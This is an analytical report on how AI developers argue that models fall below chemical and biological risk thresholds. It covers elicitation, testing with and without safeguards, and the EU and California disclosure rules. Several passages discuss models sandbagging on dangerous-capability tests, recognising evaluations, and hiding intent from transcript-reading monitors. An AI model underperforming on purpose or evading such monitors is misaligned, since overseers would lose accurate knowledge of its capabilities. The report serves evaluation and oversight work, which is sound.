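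Mowshowitz's best guess from the overall pattern of results is that the model recognised when OpenAI was testing it for dangerous capabilities and did less well, whether or not it "chose" to. There could also be more ordinary explanations. More refusals could lower some scores, and the Critical-level tests could be too narrow to register the improvement.

A week after the release, OpenAI published results that bear directly on the design bottleneck. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models supplied some of the sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. It also reports that an internal research model matched or beat specialised software on many protein-design tasks, but that the GPT-6 models were still clearly weak at predicting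 the structure of a complete protein.

Designing a protein that binds to a target falls far short of designing a pathogen, so these results don't show that GPT-6.2 is Critical. But they make it harder to rely on the old binding test, where GPT-6 Astra had scored zero in September. A model report covers the models a company is releasing, while OpenAI's framework also requires Critical safeguards during development. Outsiders can't tell from a verdict on GPT-6.2 how close OpenAI's strongest internal model is to the threshold.

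OpenAI seems to expect its models to reach its Critical threshold in biology. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement in the GPT-6.2 report that it is "beginning to prepare for crossing" that threshold, and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards. Mowshowitz doubts that the current models should be classified as Critical, but he isn't confident.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

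Google DeepMind's framework now has something like the intermediate warning levels that critics want between CB-1 and CB-2. Version 3.1 adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the critical levels, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. When a risk becomes significant but hasn't reached the critical level, Google DeepMind assesses it and takes proportionate measures. One of these levels, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances.

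An early warning of this kind could fix the vagueness of Google DeepMind's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks. With a tracked level for the same risk, Google DeepMind would have to say how far short the model fell. A model that got most users through most of the bottlenecks could then trigger extra protection before it became fully reliable. Outsiders would benefit only if Google DeepMind also published its criteria for the tracked level.

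Google DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same basic form as OpenAI's argument about its Critical threshold. Both companies identify bottlenecks and claim that the model can't get people past them. But unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind didn't connect its test scores to particular bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind now reports on its framework in separate documents. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) follows version 3 of the framework, which preceded the tracked levels. That version covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misaligned models. Google DeepMind describes the CBRN part as concerning "information risks". This description fits tests of what a model knows and can explain better than tests of what it can do with laboratory equipment. Work with laboratory equipment is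 the route to Critical that OpenAI has begun to explore with Sequitur.

Version 3.1 also raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". This builds on the RAND level that Google DeepMind claimed to meet in 2025 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Better security limits the damage if a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability turns out to be wrong.

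### Meta, xAI and Reflection AI

Meta's documentation has varied a lot from one model to another. For Llama 4, its 2025 flagship, Meta said it had run expert-designed tests of whether the model could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it did not report the results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta also disclosed no methods, no details of what the tests covered and no classification of the model under its safety framework.

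Meta published much more evidence in its 2026 report on Code World Model, a fairly small coding model, than it had about its flagship.

xAI relied on filters in 2025 instead of claiming that its strongest model was incapable. This spared it from having to show that the model was below a capability threshold, so readers have no such claim to check.

Reflection AI can't rely on safeguards as easily, because anyone who downloads its open-weight model Beam can remove them. It argued instead that Beam's high scores don't show that the model can complete laboratory work. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about GPT-5.6 but took a more cautious approach, applying safeguards unless later laboratory studies showed they were unnecessary.

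The table compares the companies' arguments. The Google DeepMind and xAI rows describe 2025 models, and Google DeepMind has since released Gemini 3 Pro. The table omits Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, but their omission is not evidence of what they do or don't publish.

| Developer and model | Verdict | Main evidence | Stated reason | What would have changed the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
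| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 (September and November 2026) | Past CB-1, below CB-2 | Expert red-teaming and planning exercises | The model lacks a specialist's originality and judgement | No published rule |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 (September and November 2026) | High, below Critical | Design tests; for GPT-6.2, also exploratory tests and two experts' opinions | GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four current design tests | Higher scores on the design tests, though OpenAI doesn't say on how many |
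| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Below its single CBRN level | Six multiple-choice tests; red-teaming with unpublished results | The model doesn't reliably get users through key bottlenecks | Not stated |
| Meta: Code World Model (2026) | Unlikely to add risk | Question sets with human scores | It does no better than open models already available | By implication, scores clearly above those models |
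| xAI: strongest model of summer 2025 | May have dangerous capabilities | Low rates of harmful answers in its own tests | Filters block misuse | Doesn't apply, since xAI made no claim of inability |
| Reflection AI: Beam (November 2026) | "Limited effect" on biological risk | SecureBio's question sets and design tasks | Question-answering doesn't show laboratory ability | No question-set score, since the reason would hold at any score |

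## Was the model tested at its full strength?

OpenAI's case that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical depends on the model's low scores in four design tests. Those scores support the verdict only if OpenAI got close to the best performance the model can give. Getting that performance, known as elicitation, requires good prompts, tools, enough time and computing budget, and sometimes further training. An attacker who puts more effort into elicitation than the developer did may get the model to do more than the report shows.

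Poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is, but not stronger. It is therefore a reason to doubt the results that developers use as evidence of weakness, such as the experts' opinions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which tools, step-by-step prompting and scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task) could each raise a model's scores to the level of a significantly larger model. In a sample table for an invented model, they show an average score of 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. If the threshold were 60%, the model would fall below it under standard conditions and exceed it under the enhanced ones.

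### What a report has to state

A reader needs at least five facts about how the developer ran a test.

| What to state | Why it matters | A case from late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The version tested, and how it differs from the released one | Earlier versions are often weaker | Most of Anthropic's red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed |
| Whether refusals and filters were active | A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer | GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on one OpenAI test, as Infobae reports |
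| Tools | Search or specialised software can supply what the model lacks | OpenAI corrected Astra's World-Class Biology score because Astra had used web search and the models compared with it had not |
| The number of attempts, and how the tester combined them | An average, a majority answer and a best attempt can differ widely | OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6 on its most common answer in 32 attempts |
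| Time and token budget | A model that runs out of budget may fail a task it could have finished | Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens on its virus-shell test |

The description also has to be specific. "Custom fine-tuning" could mean an afternoon's work or months of it, so McCaslin and colleagues ask for the data and methods. If a developer tested only an earlier version, they also ask for an estimate of how much its ability differs from the released model's. The developer could estimate this by running both versions on a harmless test that neither has saturated.

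Even a detailed report can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. Anthropic says at the start of its findings on Mythos 5.1 that it ran all the evaluations on the final version. Two pages later, it says that several scores, including those from red-teaming and the automated CB-1 tests, come from the earlier version without safeguards, and that only the automated CB-2 tests used the final version. The later, more detailed account is probably right.

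### Tests before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model before or after they apply safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that developers should do both and publish both results. They use "pre-mitigation" to mean a model that refuses nothing, which developers often have to make specially. Testing it gives an estimate of what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. Testing the "post-mitigation" model shows how well the safeguards hold against the attacks the testers tried.

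If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or just refuses to share it, in which case a jailbreak could expose it. Publishing only the results without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be, but not whether the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test safeguards even on a model with no dangerous abilities, because they will need working safeguards for a stronger successor.

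*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) compares knowledge and compliance in four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the chemistry questions in the WMDP benchmark. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with under 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1 but scored only about 45% on the questions, so a test of compliance alone would miss the difference in their knowledge. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the multiple-choice questions as a stand-in, assuming these were harmless enough not to trigger refusals.

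In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published results for a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they still refused. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to safeguarded models. In some cases, they have since had more access. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters off, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of one model, including one with no biological safeguards.

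The main evidence that a model is below a threshold comes from testing a version without safeguards, but that version isn't always the more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two ChemBio tests, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. Similarly, the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic gave to red-teamers still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the released model, so the CB-2 verdict may well still hold, but the red-teamers were not able to test the model's full ability.

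OpenAI later published an unusually clear measurement of how much refusals can lower a model's score. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the biology version of GPT-6 Astra, which was made without further training. According to Infobae, the biology version refused 9.4% of the questions on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, while Astra refused 29.2%. It scored 78.3%, 15 percentage points higher than Astra, so refusals had lowered Astra's score by at least that much.

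The comparison also provides a check on OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as right answers, which put Astra at 90% but GPT-Rosalind-6 at only 85%. If the two models differ only in how often they refuse, their real ability on this test is probably between 78% and 85%, and the adjustment overstated Astra's score by at least five points, which is an error on the side of caution. But the adjustment works only for questions with a right answer. When a model refuses to answer a red-teamer in conversation, nobody can fill in what it would have said.

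### The gpt-oss study

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can train away the refusals and run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copies back. They can also train the model to be better at biology. So testing the released model, even with its refusals removed, doesn't cover everything an attacker could do.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. If OpenAI's specialists couldn't push the model past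 the High threshold with the company's best methods, an attacker with fewer advantages probably couldn't either.

The released model scored zero on a test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human experts on that test. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that task.

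OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and about the same on SecureBio's question sets. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after retraining.

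OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public new abilities. On most tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the best of the open models, and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so its comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

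OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version, but it has limits. OpenAI tested a near-final version of the model. It mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, but it had never clearly explained why o3 was below the High threshold, so any mistake about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. OpenAI also used the best methods it had in the summer of 2025, but the weights will still be available as methods improve.

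Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably couldn't assemble the training data they used, so their estimate probably overstates the risk under the High threshold. But one skilled person could retrain the model and post the result online for novices to use, as people have already done with versions of other open models that no longer refuse.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a greater concern if the model can tell tests from real use, since it could then do badly only on tests. A model might also score low unintentionally, because it has learned to be wary of anything resembling a weapons question and so gives vaguer answers.

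Either way, a fail is weaker evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. In the earlier invented example, a fail on an easy test lowered the developer's estimate that the model had the capability from 20% to about 1%. If a capable model would also deliberately fail the test 30% of the time, the estimate would fall only to about 16%.

Anthropic looks for sandbagging by reading transcripts. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes its account of the February 2026 check. Another Claude model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually unhelpful answers. Staff reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic warned that subtle sandbagging, with no stated intention, "could easily go undetected". It also had evidence that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

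For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked a sample of 500 transcripts from the automated CB-1 tests for sandbagging. None scored above 1 out of 10, and the only very unusual one had broken down into gibberish. If sandbagging had occurred in more than about 0.6% of the transcripts from these tests, this check would very probably have caught a case, provided the grader could recognise it.

But Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1, so underperformance on those tests would change little. The sample left out the automated CB-2 tests and the red-teaming conversations on which the CB-2 verdict mostly depends. A grader that reads transcripts also relies on what the model writes, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed.

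Anthropic tried to work around this by translating the model's internal activity into words. In transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without writing that it was one. Anthropic did not consider the findings signs of significant misalignment. Its monitoring had flagged these transcripts for concerning behaviour, so they can't show how often the model recognises a biology test.

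OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-6.2 Astra report, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Its scores on the High-level biology tests also fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging here, though more from a general concern about it than because of these scores. The drop is consistent with sandbagging, but it is small, and OpenAI treats the model as High anyway. Underperformance on the Critical-level tests would matter far more. A modest rise in those scores doesn't rule it out, because the model might have been able to do better still.

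Mowshowitz suggests comparing dangerous-capability scores with scores on related harmless skills. If a model designs excellent medical proteins but fails at a similar task in a weapons test, the gap would need an explanation. Retraining a model on the tested skill, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, probably helps too, because the training rewards the model for doing well. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's RNA task, for instance, consists of sequences and scores with no stated purpose.

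### If the report gives only one budget

MCNAIR asked Anthropic to raise the computing limit on the RNA task, show how the score changed with a larger limit, or justify the limit it had chosen. A graph of scores at different limits would show whether the model had stopped improving when the test ended.

A report that gives a model's score at only one token budget doesn't show whether the model would reach the threshold with a larger one. Suppose a model scores 45% with a budget of one million tokens, and the threshold is 60%. If each doubling of the budget adds five points, the model reaches the threshold at eight million tokens, which would cost $400 at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1. If the score stays at 45% at larger budgets, an attacker gains nothing by spending more.

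Wallace and colleagues did publish a curve of this kind for gpt-oss. They had the model answer each question repeatedly, took the most common answer, and found that more attempts did not raise the score on two of their biology tests. This evidence is useful but narrow, because a majority vote corrects only random slips, not mistakes the model makes every time. Longer reasoning or better tools might still have helped. Anthropic varied the tools in its virus-shell test, with and without a specialised protein model and with different training data, but kept the same limits on time and tokens.

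Without a curve showing how the score changes with budget, the score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. The omission isn't evidence that the developer is hiding a steep rise. The possible gap between the score and the model's full ability matters more when the attacker is well funded and the score is close to the threshold. The team in Anthropic's CB-2 threat model has millions of dollars, so it could easily spend a few hundred dollars per attempt. A score just below the threshold on a small budget is therefore weak evidence about what such a team could achieve. But a model that scores close to zero with good tools and a generous budget probably lacks the ability.

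## What must be published, what may be withheld, and who checks it?

A developer that publishes a score at only one token budget may know much more about how the score changes with the budget. The European Union now requires the developer to tell a regulator, but not the public, how it elicited the model's performance. California requires less detail but makes the developer publish it. Both let the developer set its own ChemBio thresholds, so the rules mostly concern how fully it explains its conclusion, and to whom.

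### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 Code of Practice, sets out how they can do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. The experts who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

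Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is an attack or accident with CBRN weapons. The Code covers both making such weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain and making them much more harmful, which roughly correspond to the lower and higher thresholds. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. CB-2 could serve as that tier for Anthropic, although it is debatable whether anyone can measure how well a model "functionally substitutes" for a specialist.

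By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to send a report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code calls this a "Safety and Security Model Report". It can be a separate document from the public model report, and it must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin the company allowed
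- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results that help to explain the risk, with the methods, the elicitation and any human baselines
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks for them

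Critics of model reports have asked what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A company that follows the Code has to answer a version of that question for the AI Office. It could probably answer in general terms, for example that the justification would fail if experts began to find the model's ideas original.

The safety margin has to allow for poor elicitation, improvements after the tests, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that someone evades or switches off. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.07 below OpenAI's threshold on the virus-shell test. If OpenAI relied on that result in its report to the AI Office, it would have to explain why 0.07 was enough to cover all these uncertainties.

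The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. It can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the justification must be sent immediately. The company must also update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as access to new tools, a larger computing budget for each answer, a near miss, or better test methods. For its most capable models, the company must usually send an update at least every six months. An inability argument has to stay true for as long as people use the model, and the update requirement is the only rule described here that makes a developer keep checking it.

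The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the justification or the sample answers. A European reader of a model report may therefore see no more of the argument than anyone else.

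These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 came before that date. Since then, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act.

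The AI Office also needs people who can judge what it receives. In July 2025, the experts who had led the Code's drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for the Commission to change how it recruits technical specialists. They praised the existing staff but said they were few. If the office had no virologist available, a 200-page justification would satisfy the Code without getting much scrutiny.

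### California's SB 53 and other state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). Most of the duties relevant to chemical and biological risk verdicts apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

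These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. An ordinary model report can contain all this. The law doesn't require a developer to explain why its results support its conclusion, the step critics most often find missing. A developer could also comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

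The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The law excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Meta argued in support of its coding model that equally capable open models already existed, but information that people could get only from those models would not qualify for this exclusion.

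SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This could discourage overconfident claims. It might also lead a cautious lawyer to replace "the model lacks the capability" with "we found no definitive evidence that it has the capability", which is harder to prove false but tells the reader less.

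If a large developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 would probably count as material. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, or prevent the developer from making the change shortly before a launch.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell that something is missing, which isn't always clear when a report leaves a test out.

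Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and public model reports contain little about internal models. The summaries should cover systems like OpenAI's internal research model, which was better at protein design than the GPT-6 models on sale.

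The law has a gap for safeguard failures that hurt no one. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of the listed events involve death, injury or harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers for 11 months. As far as Anthropic knows, this harmed no one, so it probably didn't count as a critical safety incident. The state could still ask whether Anthropic had followed its own framework. In the EU, a near miss involving the model is one of the listed grounds for updating the report to the AI Office.

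Employees may be a better check than either regulator. Those who assess or manage these risks have in many cases seen the unredacted evidence, and would know if the published summary misrepresented it. If they have reasonable cause to believe a violation happened, the developer can't forbid them from telling the state attorney general or punish them for doing so.

Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

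| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must explain | Why the risk is acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion | What it assessed and what it found, in summary |
| What the regulator sees | The full report, with redactions only where national security laws require them | Confidential summaries about internal use, as well as what the public sees |
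| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The framework and the summaries for each new frontier model |
| What the developer may remove from the public version | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

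New York's law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit, which California's law does not.

### Why developers withhold evidence

Researchers call true information an information hazard if publishing it could help someone do harm. A full account of a red-teaming exercise, for example, might reveal which part of a weapons project the model had made easier. A report that contains nothing useful in itself might still pose a subtler risk, called an attention hazard, by alerting a malicious reader to an approach he hadn't considered.

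Developers also have reason to withhold test questions, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. This problem, called contamination, can make a good test useless because a high score may no longer be evidence of ability. Canada's AI safety institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends withholding a large proportion of each test for this reason. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the published and secret questions, and a large gap would suggest contamination.

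The third reason is commercial. A company may have spent heavily on its training data, its private tests, or its methods for getting the best performance out of a model, and a full description would help competitors. Both the EU Code and SB 53 accept this as a reason to remove material from public documents, but ISED's advice on what to withhold covers only misuse, safety and the validity of the tests.

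None of these reasons justifies withholding everything about a test. ISED suggests that evaluators who can't publish a dangerous set of questions should still describe how they made and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. A developer can also usually publish the score that would have changed its verdict. Knowing that the rule-out score was 60%, for example, wouldn't help an attacker and would help a competitor very little.

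### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the 2025 laboratory trial, has proposed rules for who should see which information from a biological safety test. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides that information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who should see it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question; the type of test; the participants' expertise; a harmless sample task; the main findings and human baselines; the study's limitations |
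| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers, key vendors | The complete threat model; the detailed design of an uplift trial; a detailed interpretation of the results; how the testers enhanced the model, for instance by fine-tuning |
| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for preventing misuse, including some government agencies | A specific way to exploit a particular model; the data used to make a model better at biology; private test questions |

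A finding that would normally be public can move to a more restricted tier if it reveals a new threat. Details of a vulnerability can become more widely available once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tiers would let readers check only some steps of an inability argument. Tier 1 would show readers roughly what the developer tested and let them compare the model's score with human experts' scores. But readers also need to know whether the misuse requires the tested skill, and whether a model without that skill could still help an attacker past the threshold. Both questions depend on the threat model, which is complete only in Tier 2. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 shows that a developer can safely publish a simplified threat model. The report named two bottlenecks, troubleshooting experiments and designing pathogens, without describing any attack.

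Elicitation is also in Tier 2, although the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted developers to disclose it publicly. As a compromise, the Forum says a public report could give the number of hours spent improving the model's performance, or mention in general terms that the model had tools. These details would show whether a developer had made a serious effort, but an outsider still couldn't tell whether a better method was available.

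Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need the evidence to check the claim, and publishing it is less risky if the claim is true, because the model can't do much harm. When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may have good reason to publish little more than the overall risk level.

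This advice worked well for the models of 2024 but is difficult to apply now. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 and below CB-2. A transcript of an expert failing to get an original idea from it might support the verdict that it is below CB-2, but might also contain an answer that would help a novice. Developers could solve part of this problem by publishing more about the argument (the criteria, the number of experts, how far they disagreed) and less of what the model wrote.

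The Forum's members are AI developers with commercial reasons to prefer secrecy. The tiers are still a reasonable starting point, because most of the restrictions make sense for safety alone. But if the companies decide what counts as hazardous, someone else should be able to look at what they have withheld.

### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

An outside organisation can run its own tests on a model before release, so that readers don't have to rely only on the developer's results. SecureBio has done this for several models and published its own reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

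OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. One version represented the model OpenAI planned to launch, and another was a copy of it without trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

Some of the results are relevant to OpenAI's argument that its models can't get experts past the design bottleneck. In one test, the model rebuilt specialised biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions recovered an average of 82% of the tools' published performance. A model that can build such software may be able to get round its own weakness at design. OpenAI's three Critical tests for GPT-5.6 did not measure this.

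In most attempts to get DNA sequences past screening software, the version of the model without refusals found a method that defeated one commercial system. SecureBio added that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Without that comment, a reader could easily have mistaken the model's record score on this task for evidence of a new and serious threat.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first, trusted users, SecureBio tested the safeguards. The model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. The low refusal rate matters because OpenAI treats the model as High and relies on safeguards to justify the release. If each high-risk question had an independent 34% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who asked ten would have a 98% chance of getting at least one answer.

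The risk is probably lower than that calculation suggests. An attacker needs consistent help over a long project, not a single answer, and OpenAI can investigate or ban a user who keeps asking dangerous questions. The safeguards may also have changed before the wider release. But a test of capabilities alone would not have revealed the 66% to readers, and a developer has little incentive to draw attention to such a figure.

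SecureBio's tests have limits too. In its summary, SecureBio describes what GPT-5.6 Sol can do but doesn't say whether the model is above or below OpenAI's Critical threshold. Its question sets cover biology, so they don't test chemical weapons capabilities. Its specialists think the model helps experts, but they had no control group, which is also a weakness of developers' own red-teaming.

### Who counts as independent?

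An outside test is less convincing if the developer paid for a particular result or could edit the report. To guard against this, SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard to five matters:

- **Access.** It asks for a version without safeguards, states which versions it tested, and says publicly if its access was inadequate.
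- **Money.** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of the tests, and it discloses this. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- **Control.** It chooses the methods and writes its own public report. The developer can read the report beforehand, but only to identify confidential business information.
- **Methods.** It publishes enough about the tests, tools and settings for readers to interpret the scores.
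- **Redactions.** It removes hazardous or legally protected material and says whether this affects the conclusions. A developer can't have a result removed because it is unfavourable.

The last rule is perhaps the most useful for readers. Suppose an evaluator withholds two of its ten findings because they are hazardous. If it says that the other eight support the same conclusion, readers can rely on the published report. If it says that the two withheld findings changed its conclusion, readers know they can't reconstruct the argument from the other eight.

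SecureBio also has its own rules to stop developers from preparing for its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely secret, doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, and reports overall scores so that a company can't see which tasks its model failed. It also forbids companies from training on any of the tests.

These rules can't make a developer invite an evaluator. A company that disliked one report could choose someone else for its next model, so an evaluator that depends on early access has some reason to avoid displeasing the company, even if its fee is guaranteed. SecureBio did publish the 66% figure, which suggests it is willing to report unwelcome results.

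The EU Code is meant to reduce this dependence. After a launch, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, can't retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A developer doesn't have to provide this access if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The European Commission also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. This is stricter than a rule against payment by results, because an evaluator that earned most of its income from one company's cost payments might comply with that rule and still be financially dependent on the company.

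### Reviews of unpublished evidence

To judge whether a developer interpreted its own evidence properly, an outsider has to see that evidence, not just test the model. In an attestation, an independent party examines material that the developer has withheld and states publicly what it found. In 2025, OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered thresholds for its biology tests, but it did not share them. An outsider could have read the dated document and confirmed that the thresholds existed before the tests, without revealing them.

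An attestation can be narrow, like that one, or cover a whole verdict. SecureBio has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic disclosed no similar review of its ChemBio verdict on Mythos 5.1. To check a verdict thoroughly, a reviewer would need all the unpublished data behind it and answers to follow-up questions. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to trust the company that wants to release the model.

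This kind of checking can find that a developer's conclusion is not adequately supported. METR reached that verdict in May 2026 about the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, after reviewing it with access to some non-public material. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed only that section and did not cover chemical or biological weapons.

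Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked, in its argument, the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

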